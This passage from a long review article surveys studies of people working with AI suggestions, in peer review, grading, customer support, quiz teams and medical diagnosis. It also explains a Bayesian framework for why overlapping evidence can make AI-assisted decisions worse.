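Their other argument is that authors who got the email used AI slightly more in their later writing. Among people who had hardly used it before, a detection program attributed 15.0% of the text in later abstracts to AI, compared with 14.2% in the control group. But the email could have encouraged people to use AI tools simply by demonstrating one, even if they ignored its advice about their paper.

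The number of revisions rose by 19.9% where all the authors contacted worked outside English-speaking countries, and by 18.9% among those early in their careers. Wang and colleagues found no detectable effect among authors in English-speaking countries or with longer careers. This fits the hope that models help most where expert criticism is scarce, but finding an effect in one group and not in another is weaker evidence than directly testing the difference between the groups. The experiment also did not measure whether the revised papers were better.

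### Comments that students would not have received

Teaching assistants are also short of time. In many university courses they must grade every answer, but explaining the grade is optional and they often skip it. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, by Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), reports a semester-long experiment with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students in a machine learning course.

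A teaching assistant first graded an answer and clicked a button to confirm the grade. For a random half of the answers, a short draft comment then appeared, which the assistant could send, edit or ignore. A model had written the draft from the question, the official solution, the grading rules and the student's answer. Course instructors had asked for grading to come first because they worried that assistants would otherwise rely on the model for the grade.

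Assistants commented on 32.5% of the answers when they had a draft and 21.7% when they didn't. Three experts on the course then compared 105 pairs of comments on answers with the same grade, without knowing which group each comment came from. They preferred the comment from the group with drafts in 65 pairs, usually because it was more specific, and the other comment in four. Most of these preferences were mild. Students rated the comments about equally useful, at 3.48 out of 5 with drafts and 3.47 without. The clearest benefit was therefore that more students got a comment.

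Assistants spent about ten seconds longer per answer on feedback when a draft was available, because they wrote more comments and had to check the drafts. Drafts made comments easier to start but gave busy assistants no new reason to write them, and the assistants' enthusiasm faded. Between the first and last assignments, the share of answers with comments fell from 50% to 21% with drafts and from 40% to 8% without.

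After seeing a draft, assistants reported in 3.9% of cases that they would have given a lower grade. Some said in interviews that drafts had helped them notice mistakes they had missed in long answers. A suggestion meant to help explain a judgement can evidently also serve as a check on it, though nobody verified that the lower grades would have been fairer.

The study compared having a draft with having none, so a reminder or a standard template might have produced some of the same gain. It also didn't test whether the extra comments helped students learn.

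### Customer support

Customer support offers a more direct measure of results, because a company can count the problems its staff resolve. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose company gave them access to an AI assistant at different times, so it could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and the agents decided whether to use them.

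Customer support agents with access to AI suggestions resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. In a 2023 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more problems per hour.

Their explanation is that the model spreads the habits of good agents. An agent who has handled thousands of chats knows which question to ask first and how to calm an angry customer. A model trained on those chats can suggest the same approach to someone in their first month, but its suggestions contain little that is new to the experienced agents. The researchers call the evidence for this explanation suggestive. They also found signs that agents learned from the assistant and became more fluent in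 English.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest later test, a randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The researchers, two of whom work for the company, gave randomly chosen agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. The agents handled the rest of the conversation themselves. Their work differed from that in the earlier study. They handled shorter chats, about refunds and deliveries, and had several open at once.

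The assistant again made agents faster on average, and customers gave them higher ratings. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. They seem to have had a more pleasant conversation without getting a better solution. A company would overestimate the benefit if it looked only at ratings and miss it if it looked only at repeat contacts.

Weaker agents gained most, as in the earlier study. The top fifth of agents received lower ratings, and more of their customers returned with the same problem. These agents used the assistant less than their colleagues did and followed it less closely when they used it, so too much trust in it probably doesn't explain the decline. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how top agents handled several conversations at once. When these agents used it in a chat, they spent longer away from that chat and replied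 more slowly in its later stages. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

Two large studies at different companies have found that the weakest customer support agents gain most from AI suggestions, while the quality of the best agents' work declines. The gains are good news for training new staff, but the decline is a reason for a company to consider more than the average effect when it decides who should have the tool.

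### Conditions that made suggestions useful

In all the deployments that researchers set up or followed from the start, people could ignore the suggestions, and many did. Most ICLR reviewers left their reviews unchanged, and when a draft was available, the teaching assistants used it in only about half of their comments. Being free to reject suggestions isn't much protection by itself, since Marta was free to reject her schedule too. It helps more when the person already knows the case. An ICLR reviewer had read the paper and a teaching assistant had graded the answer, so each could usually recognise a pointless suggestion quickly. A support agent could ask the customer. A reviewer who gives an unread paper to a model and submits the result is just as free to reject what it wrote, but has no good basis for deciding whether to.

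Mistakes also caused fairly little trouble for the people using the suggestions. A reviewer lost a minute to a useless suggestion, and a support agent who sent a wrong answer could often correct it in the next message. Mistakes can be more serious for the person on the receiving end. A student may not realise that a comment is wrong, and an author whose paper is rejected because of a poor review may wait months for another chance.

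None of the experiments varied these conditions, so it isn't certain that they explain the gains. Alibaba's best agents knew their work and could ignore the assistant, and their service still got worse. Even an optional suggestion takes some attention, which isn't worth it for someone who would have done well without the suggestion. Ni and colleagues therefore advise companies against giving every agent the same tool in the same way.

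## Do people decide better with a suggestion than without one?

A diagnosis or a choice between two products usually has a right answer, so researchers can compare how often people reach it alone, how often they reach it with a suggestion, and how often the AI reaches it alone. People generally decide better with a suggestion than without one, but when the AI is better at the task than they are, they tend to do worse with its suggestions than it would have done alone. Researchers disagree about whether this is due to people or to the way most experiments test them.

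### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the systems were older than today's language models, so the results serve best as a baseline.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people working without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), than the better of the person or the AI working alone. On the measures the researchers chose, an organisation would on average have done better to find out whether the person or the AI was stronger and let that one work alone.

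Two tasks from one of the experiments show how much the outcome depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. The AI was equally accurate on both, and the participants came from the same pool.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People were barely better than a coin toss at spotting fake reviews, and involving them lowered the AI's accuracy by four points. They were good at identifying birds, and on that task people and AI together did better than either alone. The averages follow the same pattern. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

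In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own judgement and when to trust the AI's. This would explain both rows of the table, though it remains a hypothesis.

The kind of task mattered too. The person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when it was to create something. The gain for creating could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work contains routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI, such as filling in the details of a picture. In most of the decision experiments,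 the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between their answers. Only three experiments gave each side its own part of the job in advance. Their average result was positive, but far too uncertain to show whether dividing the work helps.

Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no detectable difference on average. Results varied widely between experiments, and these factors explain only some of the variation. The same researchers' later analysis of generative AI found a shortfall of 0.35, which suggests that the problem persists with newer systems.

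### Experiments that never reveal the answer

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that at least some participants received outcome feedback, meaning the right answer after each case, in only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never learned how well they or the AI had done.

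Feedback seemed to matter most in experiments where the AI explained its answers.

| What participants received | Effect sizes | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible because a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one, and people who see the outcomes may learn to tell the difference.

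The evidence is correlational, because none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as a task that was easier to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for each factor in the original meta-analysis, and the direction of the effects did not change. Still, the positive estimate is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

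In a related argument that Berger and colleagues take up, Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline point out that many experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to work out the right answer. It is unfair to blame mistakes in those experiments on human bias.

Suppose a participant is 70% sure that a hotel review is genuine, and the AI calls it fake. The participant should stay with "genuine" if the AI is right about 60% of such reviews, but switch if it is right about 90%. A participant who doesn't know the AI's accuracy can only guess whether to switch, so an experimenter who counts the guess as overreliance or underreliance learns little about that person's judgement.

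This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about human bias from such experiments. It is a weaker objection to the results themselves, because people and the AI together still did worse than the AI alone, whatever the cause. Many real jobs also lack feedback. A recruiter seldom finds out how a rejected candidate would have performed, so an experiment without feedback may be a fair model of recruitment even if it is a poor test of what people could learn.

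### Quiz players with AI teammates

The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* had much more opportunity to learn. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 matches with 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before each round, a team picked two agents, which it knew only by nickname. On the bonus questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

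| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players, before seeing the agents' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| At least one of the players and agents | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is clear synergy. The teams even beat the better agent on each question, though nobody could have reliably picked that agent in advance. They occasionally found a right answer after discussing several wrong ones.

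The players' own knowledge explains only a little of the gain. Judging by the last three rows, they alone had the right answer on about 3.6% of the questions (81.2 minus 77.6). Choosing well between the agents could have added much more, since a perfect pick would have scored 18 points higher than a random one. The players got better at choosing during the tournament. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. This fits the argument about learning, though the experiment had no comparison group that played without seeing how the agents performed.

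Agents misled the players more by agreeing with them than by disagreeing. When one agent repeated the players' own wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases (60.7% in the version published in July 2026). The players may have taken the agreement as independent confirmation, an error called correlation neglect when both answers rest on the same evidence. Teams that followed the agents' confidence ratings in such disputes were right only 52.3% of the time.

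On another type of question, an agent could answer without asking anyone, but its team could mute it. One agent answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, and its team asked to mute it immediately. The researchers estimate that muting agents gained points for eight of the nine teams. Most teams acted too late, though, after an agent had already lost them points. So people can help by deciding when an AI should work alone, as well as by checking what it produces.

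Office work is unlikely to produce gains this large. The question writers looked for questions that people and AI would find hard for different reasons, so each had something to contribute. Players would also have less to add if they worked with newer models.

### A search tool that was wrong about one car

The quiz players knew their subject and had formed an answer before they saw any suggestion. People who use a language model to look something up often have neither advantage. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles by finding out which car in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave them either an ordinary search engine or a tool that answered questions with GPT-3.5.

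The tool cut the average time people needed for each pair from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. It made no clear difference to accuracy on the first four pairs. The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because the model tended to give the wrong cargo space for one of the cars, a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. On that pair, 47% of people with the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine.

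How people questioned the tool made a large difference. Of the 51 people using it, 30 asked a single question about the fifth pair, usually by pasting in the whole task. Twenty-three of them received a wrong answer and based their choice on it. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all received accurate figures and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again to check it, and people who used the tool rated it as reliable as others rated the search engine. The 47% shows what can happen when someone has no other source to compare with the answer, but it doesn't estimate how often such tools mislead people, because the researchers picked a question that the model got wrong.

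In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers highlighted doubtful figures in red, meaning those with a probability of 50% or less in the model's output. They switched the tool to GPT-3, an even older model, because it provided these probabilities. On the pair with the wrong figure, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting and 53% with red highlighting. When more probable numbers also appeared in green, the share was 58%. The improvement came largely from people who noticed a red number and asked again.

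However, the highlights were unusually accurate. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the difficult pair, so red numbers mostly appeared where an answer was likely to be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that people will act on an accurate warning, but not that models will provide one. The confidence ratings from 16 different agents helped the quiz players much less.

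### Physicians and written cases

Medicine offers a harder test, because physicians have years of training and know how much harm a mistake can do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians worked through written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored their diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt the researchers prepared.

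The physicians may have benefited so little from the model's ability because they asked poor questions, held on to their first impressions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the trial tested none of these explanations.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians used the same family of models in a more structured way. The system made its own diagnoses and described where they agreed and disagreed with the physician's. Physicians scored 85% when the model answered first and 82% when they answered first, against 75% with conventional resources. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they see a suggestion, but it brought no overall advantage here. The 75% came from the initial answers of the physicians who answered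 first, so some of that group's improvement after consulting the model may have come from looking at the case twice.

A newer model helped physicians more, but they were still less accurate than the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. Participants listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

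The physicians erred far more often by ignoring GPT-5's good suggestions than by following its bad ones. In 178 cases, the physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but the physician adopted the right diagnosis in only 85 of them. Of 69 first answers that were right, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion.

Physicians in another study followed bad advice more readily. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a model's answer and the passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the model's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the questions.

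Physicians followed the model more often when they thought a citation supported its answer, whether or not that answer was right. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched in 76.9% of cases if they thought a citation supported the model's answer, and in 34.0% if they didn't. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 with it. Those last numbers are small, and nobody varied the citations at random. Careful readers should check the source, as these physicians did, but a passage can discuss the disease the model suggested without showing that the patient has it, and checking sometimes led physicians to give up a right answer.

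The two general medicine studies used the same written cases and scoring scheme, but one reports medians and the other averages. The kidney and skin studies each used their own cases and measures, so their figures can be compared only within a row.

| Cases and model | Physicians without the model | Physicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, GPT-4, used freely | 74% | 76% | 92% |
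| General medicine, GPT-4, structured exchange | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Skin disease, Llama 4 with cited sources | 71% | 83% | about 86% |

(The paper on the structured exchange gives both 87% and 90% for the model alone. The 86% for skin disease is the model's score on the larger pool from which most of the questions came.)

In every row, physicians did better with the model than without it, though the gain in the first row is negligible. They did not beat the model alone in any row. In the structured exchange, the gap between them and the model was small enough that it could be due to chance, which suggests that how physicians use a model can matter as much as which model they use.

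The measured benefit also depends on what help the comparison group may use. The kidney specialists without GPT-5 had no competing source of help, which probably made the model's benefit look larger. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, gave both groups internet search. Physicians diagnosed 28.0% of rare diseases correctly with search alone and 49.4% when they also had RaDaR, a model trained to diagnose such diseases. Both groups took about the same time per case. But physicians with RaDaR had high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their incorrect diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for those with search alone. A physician who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may not order the test that would correct it.

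Not every recent trial has found that suggestions improve decisions. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomized trial of Prof. Valmed, a model that European regulators had cleared for medical use. The model saved time on each case but did not make diagnoses more accurate.

### From written cases to patients

In a written case, somebody has already talked to the patient, examined them and decided what to write down. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary practice by using the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from a Google model called AMIE and one without. Heart specialists then judged the assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE's help.

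The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of the others. The trial doesn't report how AMIE's own assessments would have compared, so it is evidence of augmentation but doesn't show whether there was synergy.

The paper does give some examples of what the cardiologists contributed. In one case, AMIE reported an abnormality of the heart muscle that wasn't in the scan report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, AMIE had two measurements of the heart's pumping but not their dates, and concluded that they must contain an error because they disagreed. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that the patient had received treatment between the two tests.

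The largest of these trials measured what happened to patients. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's primary care. About half of the officers had a model that read their notes as they worked and alerted them when something looked wrong.

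Reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had the model. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the model, but this could still be due to chance. Failures were so rare that even a trial of this size could easily have missed a modest benefit.

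The officers also left much of the advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. If the panel was right, the trial is better evidence about the effect of giving clinicians good advice than about the effect of their following it.

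*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026) describes health workers at two clinics in Nigeria who were more willing to change their plans. They drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after a model commented. Physicians at the clinics treated the same patients and judged both versions without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. On average, though, their diagnoses came no closer to the physicians', and they followed advice that matched the physicians' decisions only slightly more often than advice that didn't. They were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones, as one would expect from the hotel-review experiment.

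### What the person still adds as models improve

Better models make it harder for a reviewer to improve on them, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before. Suppose a model gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Reviewing then improves on the model alone only if

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*).

In an invented example, the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors and spoils 5% of the right answers.

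| Out of 100 cases | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a reviewer | 80 | 95 |
| Errors corrected | 8 of 20 | 2 of 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 4 of 80 | about 5 of 95 |
| Right after review | 84 | about 92 |

The reviewer raises the weaker model's total by four right answers but lowers the stronger model's by about three. The pair still gets more answers right with the stronger model than with the weaker one. To improve on the stronger model's total, the reviewer would have to change no more than about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, which means overruling it less often and only with good reason.

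This doesn't make the person redundant in the jobs the trials describe. Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation. The choice is then between a person with the model and a person without it, and the evidence mostly favours using the model. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their 92% as support for leaving diagnosis to a model, because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case.

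The trials may understate what physicians can add, because most gave the physician and the model the same summary. A physician who has no more information than the model can add little beyond a second opinion on its answer. The cardiologist who found the missing treatment did better by looking at a part of the patient's chart that AMIE couldn't access. Marta could likewise have caught the clash in her schedule by calling the technician.

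## Why can an accurate suggestion make a decision worse?

When an AI agent shared the quiz players' wrong answer, the players may have counted one piece of evidence as two, a mistake called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically how much this mistake harms decisions. "Bayesian" refers to the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The framework explains how a suggestion can contain real information and still leave the person who receives it worse off.

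### What a second source is worth

One of their examples is a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Among a million people, each would flag 700 of the 1,000 who are ill and 9,990 of the 999,000 who are not. Based on either flag alone, a patient therefore has only a 6.5% chance of being ill.

Now suppose that the doctor and the AI use different evidence, so their mistakes are unrelated. 490 of the people who are ill get flagged by both, but only about 100 of the healthy ones do, because that takes two separate mistakes. A patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being ill, which might be high enough to justify a risky treatment that neither flag would justify alone.

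The second flag is much weaker evidence if the doctor and the AI looked at the same X-ray and the same harmless shadow misled them both. In the extreme case, the AI flags exactly the same patients as the doctor, and the chance of illness stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83.1%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Information overlap, which Amin and colleagues write as λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. It is 0 when everything the AI contributes is new to the person and 1 when nothing is. Overlap alone only makes a suggestion less useful. It makes the decision worse only if the person also fails to allow for it, an error called correlation neglect.

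People who use language models can easily create overlap themselves. Marta pasted her notes into her request, so all the model's information about this loan came from her. Checking its dates against those notes could show her only whether the model had copied them correctly. The extra day for the crates, however, came from outside her notes.

Amin and colleagues express the effect of a suggestion as a difference between two quantities:

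gain = *v*(*A* | *H*) − *M*

Here *v*(*A* | *H*) is the value of the AI's information, *A*, to a person who already has the information *H*. It is how much the person's expected error would fall if they used the suggestion perfectly. *M*, for misuse, is the extra error from combining *A* and *H* imperfectly. If *M* is larger than *v*(*A* | *H*), the suggestion makes decisions worse on average. The identity is exact for several common measures of error, including the one in the example below.

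An AI's score when it works alone measures neither quantity. A new version may score higher because it has improved at things its user already knows, which adds little to *v*(*A* | *H*). The framework also implies that the more a perfect user already knows, the less they gain from a given AI. That fits the finding that experienced support agents gained little from suggestions.

### A worked example

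Suppose Marta has to estimate how many people will visit the exhibition. She has attendance figures from past exhibitions and some information of her own, such as advance bookings, and then she sees an AI's forecast. A source's precision is higher the closer its estimates tend to be to the truth. Let *p* be the precision of the past figures, *h* that of her own information, *a* that of the AI's information, and *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*.

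Error here means the average squared gap between an estimate and the truth. Marta's expected error without the AI is 1/(*p* + *h*). The AI also knows the past figures, so its error alone is 1/(*p* + *a*). If Marta gives each source the weight its precision deserves but neglects the overlap, her expected error with the AI is

1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

The first part is the error she would have if the sources were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, which disappears when λ is zero.

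Let *p* and *h* both equal 1, and let λ be 0.67, so that Marta already has about two thirds of the AI's information. Her error alone is 0.50. With a weak AI whose precision is 0.3, *T* is 2.3 and her error rises to 0.435 + 0.076 = 0.511. The last column of the table applies the same framework to the case where Marta allows for the overlap correctly.

| AI's precision (*a*) | Marta alone | AI alone | Marta with AI, neglecting overlap | Marta with AI, allowing for overlap |
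|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weak AI's forecast could have reduced her error by 0.009, but counting the shared evidence twice adds 0.020, so her error rises by 0.011. When the AI is as precise as she is, she does better with it than either does alone, even though she still ignores the overlap. The strongest AI also helps her, but it does better alone than she does with it.

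The AI helps Marta when its precision is above 0.68, and above 1.10 the AI alone does better than the two of them together, so synergy is possible only between these thresholds. Below 0.68 the AI does little harm in this example. A precision of 0.3 is close to the worst case and raises her error by only about 2%. She loses more by not getting the full benefit of the better AIs.

The harm disappears when the overlap λ is below 0.5, because most of the AI's information is then new to Marta. Even a very weak AI helps her, and the AI has to be more precise (about 1.55 if λ is 0.45) before it does better alone than with her. When λ is above 0.75, Marta with the AI is never the best choice. Marta alone is best until the AI's precision reaches hers, and after that the AI alone is best. Only the 0.75 cutoff depends on the values of *p* and *h*.

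### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that professionals make this mistake. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients, with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was an image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays, not a language model. It gave a probability for each condition and could not explain its answer or respond to questions. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

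The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them, but on average they became no more accurate. They improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' assessment.

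The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, so too much trust doesn't explain the result. In the model that best described their behaviour, they gave the prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own judgement a weight of 0.88. If the two had been independent, the right weight for each would have been 1. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how AI advice changes beliefs, also found that people underweighted the advice.

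Too little trust can't explain the harm by itself either, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up with a better estimate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, which can move an estimate in the wrong direction.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the chance at 60%, and then an AI that looked at the same X-ray puts it at 30%. If the radiologist has already considered whatever raised the AI's estimate above 10%, the AI's lower figure may well be a reason to doubt that the patient has the condition. But a radiologist who treats the 30% as independent evidence might become more suspicious, because it is three times the usual rate.

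The radiologists' estimates followed this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, whereas an ideal user would have lowered them. The researchers calculated that ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases seeing the AI's prediction did make the radiologists less accurate.

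This is good but indirect evidence of correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the neglect by comparing a few models of how radiologists might combine the evidence. They didn't vary the overlap experimentally, and they hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance. The best model correctly predicts the direction of the effects but underestimates their size. They also tested a simple alternative, that radiologists just report the higher of the two probabilities, and it fitted the data less well.

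Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should handle each case, given how the radiologists behaved. They found that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Amin and colleagues' equations give the same result when overlap is high, which is plausible when the radiologist and the AI read the same image. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether any of this applies to generative AI.

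### A test with language models

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, applies the Bayesian framework to people who used language models. It allows for people who neglect only part of the overlap or who trust the AI too little or too much. The data come from ChatBench, an earlier study in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The 315 people in the analysis answered each question alone and then again after consulting GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b.

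People's accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Kong and colleagues estimate that these people gave the AI's information only a little over a quarter of the ideal weight. The overlap between people and models was low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was highest in mathematics (about 0.20), where people and models probably use the same standard methods, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

In this version of the framework, an AI can harm people who trust it so little only if the overlap is above about 0.86, even if they ignore the overlap completely. The framework therefore predicts no average harm in this study, and there was none. This result is a weak test of the framework because the conditions for harm never arose.

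The data also suggest that people didn't ignore the overlap completely, but they can't show how much people allowed for it. One estimation method suggests that they noticed about a third of it, and another suggests that they noticed all of it. The first method also gives a much higher estimate of the overlap itself, 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama. Researchers evidently don't yet have a reliable way to measure overlap, so an organisation could hardly use the thresholds to decide who should have an AI.

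GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for people who used it. Llama alone scored 78.7% and people with Llama 79.5%, which is effectively a tie. To see how much accuracy people lost by trusting the AI too little, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's when they disagreed, using only the person's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question.

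The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while the participants had done so in 70%. Following the rule would have raised their accuracy to 87.7%, nearly as high as GPT-4o's. With Llama, it would have lowered their accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues attribute this to people being able to read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule couldn't do.

Advising people to trust AI more would therefore have helped those with the stronger model and perhaps hurt the others. The framework gives another reason for caution, which is that distrust limits the damage from double counting when an AI is weak and mostly repeats what its user knows. Once the AI is strong, the same distrust becomes harmful, because the user ignores good advice and the AI alone overtakes them sooner.

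### Does the AI alone always win in the end?

Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone will eventually make the best decisions. This would help explain why a person and an AI together so often do worse than the better of the two alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues found. But the conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold.

One assumption is that people never learn to allow for overlap. In the framework, a person who allowed for it perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues leave learning to future work. Berger and colleagues' case for outcome feedback is encouraging, but such feedback mainly shows people how often an AI is right. Marta could know exactly how often the AI is right and still not realise that its forecast rests on her own bookings.

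The framework also assumes that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves. The AI improves by drawing more evidence at random from a fixed pool, so it picks up more of what the person knows. In the example, the AI has about 94% of Marta's information when its precision reaches 1.4 and all of it at about 1.49, when she has nothing left to add.

Learning to account for the overlap would therefore help Marta less as the AI's precision rises. At a precision of 1.10, where the AI alone overtakes Marta if she neglects the overlap, perfect use of the forecast would give her an error of 0.447, compared with the AI's 0.476. At 1.4, perfect use would beat the AI alone by only 0.002. Teaching people about overlap is most useful before the AI has nearly all the information they have.

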